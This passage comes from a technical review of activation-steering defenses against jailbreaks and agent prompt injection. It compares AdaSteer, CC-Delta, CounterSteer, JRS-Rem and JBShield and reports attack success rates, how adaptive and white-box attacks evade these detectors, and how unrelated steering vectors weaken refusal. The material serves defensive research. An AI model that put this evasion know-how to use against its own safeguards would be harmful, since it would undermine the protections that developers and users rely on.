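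Suppose every benign activation has the form (a, 0), so P keeps only the second entry. Let r be (3, 1), and let a harmful prompt have the activation (4, 2). If Δ has the rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 0.5), it maps (4, 2) to r and the benign activation (5, 0) to (0, 0). Real benign activations don't fit this form exactly, so the team treats their smallest components as zero.

The results are strong for short prompts. Apart from the fixed vector, the best competing method still let through 13–27% of attacks, depending on the model.

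The matrix has one clear advantage with long contexts, which is that it pushes harder when an attack moves the activation further. An attack that moves it to (4, 6) gets a push of 3r instead of r. But a harmless prompt unlike any in the benign sample, with an activation of (5, 4), would get a push of 2r. The harmless tests used short questions, so they don't show how the matrix affects a long list of translation examples. The developer could add such lists to the benign sample, but P would then erase every direction they use. If harmful and harmless demonstrations move activations in the same directions, as the shared-mechanism argument suggests, Δ would have little left to act on.

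Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, instead vary the strength of the push:

h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The vector v₁ is the average activation on harmful requests the model refused, minus the average on harmful requests it answered. The team measured the position p of each answered request along v₁ and found how strong a push made the model refuse. They then fitted a line, λ₁ = wp + b, so that prompts further from refusal get a stronger push.

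This position can't separate attacks from ordinary prompts by itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks with nonsense strings averaged −26, while ordinary instructions averaged −51 and so got a slightly stronger push toward refusal. The second term corrects for this by using a prompt's position along another direction, from answered harmful requests to answered harmless ones. On this direction, harmless prompts averaged between 6 and 18, and jailbreaks between −26 and −13. The term's strength, λ₂, rises with this position, and the term moves harmless prompts back toward compliance. Llama answered 98% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous with the second term and 74% without it.

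In AdaSteer's formula, v₂ is a multiple of v₁, so the method moves activations along a single line and uses the second position only to decide how far to move them.

AdaSteer cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 55% to 8% on Llama, from 59% to 8% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 70% to 14% on Gemma 2 9B. These averages are calculated from the results for each attack; the paper reports a different average for undefended Llama, 62%. With the best competing method, the average success rate was still 20–30%. The models answered a larger share of harmless but suspicious questions on Llama and Gemma, but the share fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

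The figures for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer aren't comparable, even though the two teams used the same models and share several members. For example, a role-play attack called AIM succeeded against undefended Qwen 8% of the time in the AdaSteer tests and 75% in the AlphaSteer tests.

Whether AdaSteer would slow a growing attack depends on the slope w of its fitted line. In a single layer, with v₁ scaled to length 1 and λ₂ at zero, steering moves an activation from position p to p + wp + b, or (1 + w)p + b. If w is −0.5 and b is 10, a short attack at −20 ends up at 0, but a long one at −80 ends up at −30. With this slope, half of any extra shift remains, so the attack still grows. Only w = −1 would bring every attack to the same position. Zhao and colleagues chose the line to make the model refuse short attacks, so it won't necessarily cancel the whole shift from a long one.

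### A more selective fixed vector

CC-Delta is designed to find a direction that affects jailbreaks more than ordinary text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of them zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has about 131,000 entries.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak. They compared the features only on the words of the request itself, so the jailbreak's own wording didn't enter the comparison directly. Over 2,020 such pairs, they used a statistical test to find features that changed consistently, and ranked them by the size of the typical change relative to its spread. Steering then shifts the top features back:

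z′ = z + α(m ⊙ δ)

Here z is the list of features, δ is the average change from jailbreak to plain request, and m is 1 for each chosen feature and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and α is the strength.

This shift changes the activation in the same way for every prompt. The autoencoder turns features back into an activation by multiplying them by a matrix W and adding a constant, so the shift always adds αW(m ⊙ δ) to the activation, whatever z was. Assogba and colleagues point this out and compute the vector in advance, which avoids a 13- to 29-fold slowdown of the steering step. Because CC-Delta adds a fixed vector, enough demonstrations can outweigh it in the additive formula.

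They tested 4,848 prompts covering 12 jailbreaks. The safety score below is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers on a 100-point scale, so it isn't a success rate. For the two steering methods, the team chose the safest setting that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points:

| Model | No defense | Safety reminder in the prompt | Ordinary steering vector | CC-Delta | Latent adversarial training |
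|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54 | 60 | 60 | 63 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 64 | 70 | 71 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 77 | 67 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 64 | 57 | 70 | 80 |

CC-Delta beat the ordinary vector on every model, though barely on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, a few sentences of safety instructions did better than CC-Delta without reducing usefulness. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its activations, was the safest method on every model. It made Llama much less useful, but on Qwen it lowered usefulness by 1.7 points, compared with 5.3 for CC-Delta. Raising CC-Delta's strength until safety reached about 99 made the models write mostly incoherent text.

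### How few of the attacks were long

The three studies used 19 named attacks in total, none of which was a many-shot attack or a long conversation. The closest, in the CC-Delta tests, was a data-format prompt with a few harmful demonstrations, much like the one Ball and colleagues used. Assogba and colleagues left this attack out of the data they used to choose features, and CC-Delta still improved safety on a group that combined it with six attacks that rewrite the request. Results with a few demonstrations provide little evidence about how steering would work against 256.

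However, CC-Delta's method of choosing features would suit a many-shot test, because it requires the harmful request to appear word for word in the attack, and a many-shot prompt ends with that request. Researchers could compare the final question's features after 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 harmful demonstrations. On Llama, short jailbreaks mostly weakened features that were active when the request appeared alone. If harmful demonstrations weaken the same features, a steering vector built from short jailbreaks might help against long ones.

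### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong and colleagues used only benign data to build one vector to make models more willing to answer and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors worked as intended but also made the models less safe.

The vector for willingness to answer was a particularly bad bargain on Llama 3 8B. It lowered refusals of 100 harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised harmful answers to 400 plainly worded harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B, with no jailbreak at all. Automated jailbreaks also became more effective on that model:

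| Attack | Harmful requests | No steering | Willingness vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The two smaller tests are noisy, since a rise from 10% to 14% is only two more successes. The increases for CoP are less likely to be noise.

A steering vector for an unrelated trait can weaken refusal if it points partly against the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along that direction is above 2, and a harmful request puts it at 3. Adding a vector for JSON output with a component of −1.5 lowers it to 1.5, so the model answers. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of an answer, which fits this explanation because a model usually commits to refusing or complying there. They also plotted harmful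 prompts moving into the harmless region, but this is weaker evidence because the plot's two-dimensional projection distorts distances.

The JSON method also weakened refusal, even though its steering strength depends on the prompt. It adjusts the strength for each activation to bring the component along the JSON direction to a fixed target.

If such a vector also made models more willing to follow harmful demonstrations, an attacker would need fewer demonstrations. In the invented formula from earlier, where the log-odds are −6 + √N, a side effect that added 2 to the log-odds would lower the crossover from 36 shots to 16. A developer who steers for any purpose should therefore repeat the safety tests with the steering on. Xiong and colleagues had some early success building the willingness vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts.

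### Attackers who respond to the defense

PAIR, one of the attacks in the table above, is partly adaptive. A second language model rewrites the request up to twenty times, using the target's answers, but the method isn't designed to defeat steering. CC-Delta was still much less effective against PAIR than against the fixed attacks. With the same 10-point limit on lost usefulness, it raised Llama's safety score under PAIR only from 17 to 32, which is less than half of the undefended model's score on the fixed attacks. An ordinary steering vector raised it only to 18.

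The most detailed test against an attacker who knows about the defense comes from Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*. The attacks are prompt injections, planted in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. The defense subtracts a direction d, associated with following such instructions, from every token of the retrieved text while the model reads it:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − cd) / ‖h − cd‖

The number c sets the strength, and the division restores the activation's original length. If h is (6, 8), d is (1, 0) and c is 6, the subtraction gives (0, 8), and rescaling to the original length of 10 gives (0, 10).

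CounterSteer edits all retrieved text, so it has no detector for an attacker to evade. It also edits the source of the attack, so later tokens attend to text the defense has already changed.

On a fixed set of 180 cases, CounterSteer cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 7.9% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% on Qwen3 30B. Both agents kept about 94% of their performance on ordinary tasks. These are the results of harder tests on gpt-oss-20b:

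| Attack | What the attacker has | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds of automatic rewriting | The defended agent's behavior | 67% | 18% |
| 24 wordings per case, aimed at one argument of a legitimate action | The agent's outputs | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Text optimized with gradients | The weights and the exact steering vector and strength | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Replay of attacks people wrote for a public contest | No access to this model | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |

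The automatic rewriting succeeded about a quarter as often with the defense as without it. The result on Qwen3 30B was similar, with success falling from 73% to 19%. Most of the remaining success came from the starting prompts. Six rounds of rewriting added only about 3 percentage points, though more rounds might add more. The replay is large but isn't adaptive, since nobody designed those attacks to get past CounterSteer.

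The defense is weaker against the attacks in the second row, where the agent takes the action its user wanted but with a detail chosen by the attacker, such as the recipient of a message. Each attempt worked 30% of the time, down from 71% without the defense, but an attacker needs only one success. If attempts were independent, at least one in 24 would almost always succeed. In practice, at least one succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, because some cases resisted every wording. Attempts to make the agent take a completely different action worked only 0.7% of the time, and at least one of 24 succeeded in 3 of 18 cases. SecAlign, a defense that fine-tunes the model, failed in 1 of 18 cases in the harder test. Fine-tuning did better than steering here, as it had when Ackerman and Panickssery's speaker vectors failed against many-shot attacks.

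Steering retrieved text also makes it harder for the model to use. When Russinovich put test questions inside the steered part of the prompt, mathematics scores didn't change, but multiple-choice scores fell by 10.8 points and instruction-following scores by 15.2. Random vectors of the same size hurt performance on ordinary agent tasks even more, so disturbing the activations in any direction seems to cause much of the damage. In a pilot, Russinovich also found that AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector, so AlphaSteer's results on short jailbreaks should be treated with caution.

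### Measuring the shift before removing it

Models that accept images give a defender an unusual opportunity, because the host can run the same text with and without the image and see what the image changed. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, use this in a defense called JRS-Rem. They take the direction d from the average activation on refused requests to the average on successful jailbreaks, using 50 of each, and scale it to length 1. If Δh is the change caused by the image, then

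s = Δh · d, and h′ = h − sd when s/‖Δh‖ is above 0.2

The correction is as large as the image's effect along d, so a stronger attack gets a stronger correction. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, JRS-Rem reduced the success rate of one set of harmful requests with images from 74–85% to 9–12%, depending on the type of image. Scores on two benchmarks of ordinary ability didn't change, and the score on a third fell by half a point. Wei and colleagues report that attack success stayed low when the attacker had full access to the model and took the defense into account.

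This is close to what a defender would want for long contexts, which is to measure what the context did and then remove the harmful part. But JRS-Rem doesn't defend against jailbreaks that use only text. Its comparison run leaves out the image. To do the same with a text prompt, the host would have to know which parts to leave out, and in that case it could just delete them.

The threshold would also need to change. If an image shifts the activation by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, and JRS-Rem applies the correction. A long prompt might shift the activation by (3, 30), with the same harmful component but many unrelated changes, so the ratio would be about 0.1 and JRS-Rem would not apply the correction.

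### A defense that failed and its replacement

JBShield compares a prompt's activations with two directions, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if it scores high on both. A second component uses the same directions to counteract the attack. Its developers reported 0% attack success on Llama 3 8B in some settings, including against attacks they modified to weaken the defense.

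Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a stronger attack that uses access to the model's weights and knowledge of the defense. Across five configurations on Llama 3 8B, it got past the detector and produced harmful answers 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at most. Against the full system, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each type didn't fix the problem.

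Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector that measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens. It flags prompts whose 15 measurements form a combination unlike those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. It separated their attack from other prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded at most 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging, but Derya and Sunar designed both the detector and the attack on it, and JBShield had also looked strong when its own developers tested it.

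A detector of this kind might flag a harmless prompt with 200 examples because its length alone produces an unusual pattern. The host would then block the learning from examples that users want. To avoid this, developers would need to include long harmless prompts when calibrating the detector.

These attacks require the model's weights, so they are mainly a threat to hosts that serve open models.

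### Adding demonstrations as a way to adapt

Anyone with text access can add demonstrations, but none of the attacks on these defenses varied their number, so the results can't show whether any of the defenses slows the growth of an attack. The formulas do suggest how each one would respond:

| Defense | Size of the push as demonstrations accumulate |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal vector, CC-Delta | Stays the same |
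| CounterSteer | Stays the same for each token, but covers every token of the retrieved text |
| AdaSteer | Grows with the shift away from refusal, at a rate fitted to short attacks |
| AlphaSteer | Grows with the part of the activation that benign prompts lack |
| JRS-Rem | Matches the shift along one direction, once past the threshold |

CounterSteer's approach is the most interesting of these for many-shot attacks, because it could reduce what each demonstration contributes. In the invented formula, halving every contribution changes the log-odds to −6 + (√N)/2 and moves the crossover from 36 shots to 144, while a fixed push of −3 moves it only to 81. But CounterSteer doesn't edit the user's own messages, where many-shot demonstrations usually are, and extending it to those messages would also edit harmless examples. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, steering also shifted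 the curve without noticeably reducing the contribution of each shot.

The missing test would measure how attack success changes with the number of shots, with the defense on and an attacker who knows about it. It should run from a few shots to the model's full context window, and let the attacker choose the demonstrations after seeing how the defended model responds. The number of attempts also matters. If a 256-shot prompt works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

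The same test should include defenses that only add text, such as a warning or SafeEnd's refused request, and give the attacker an equal chance to adapt to them. It should also measure how well the model learns from harmless demonstrations at every length. Llama 3.1 8B would be a practical choice because AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and CC-Delta already have settings for it, many-shot attacks work on it, and it accepts long prompts.
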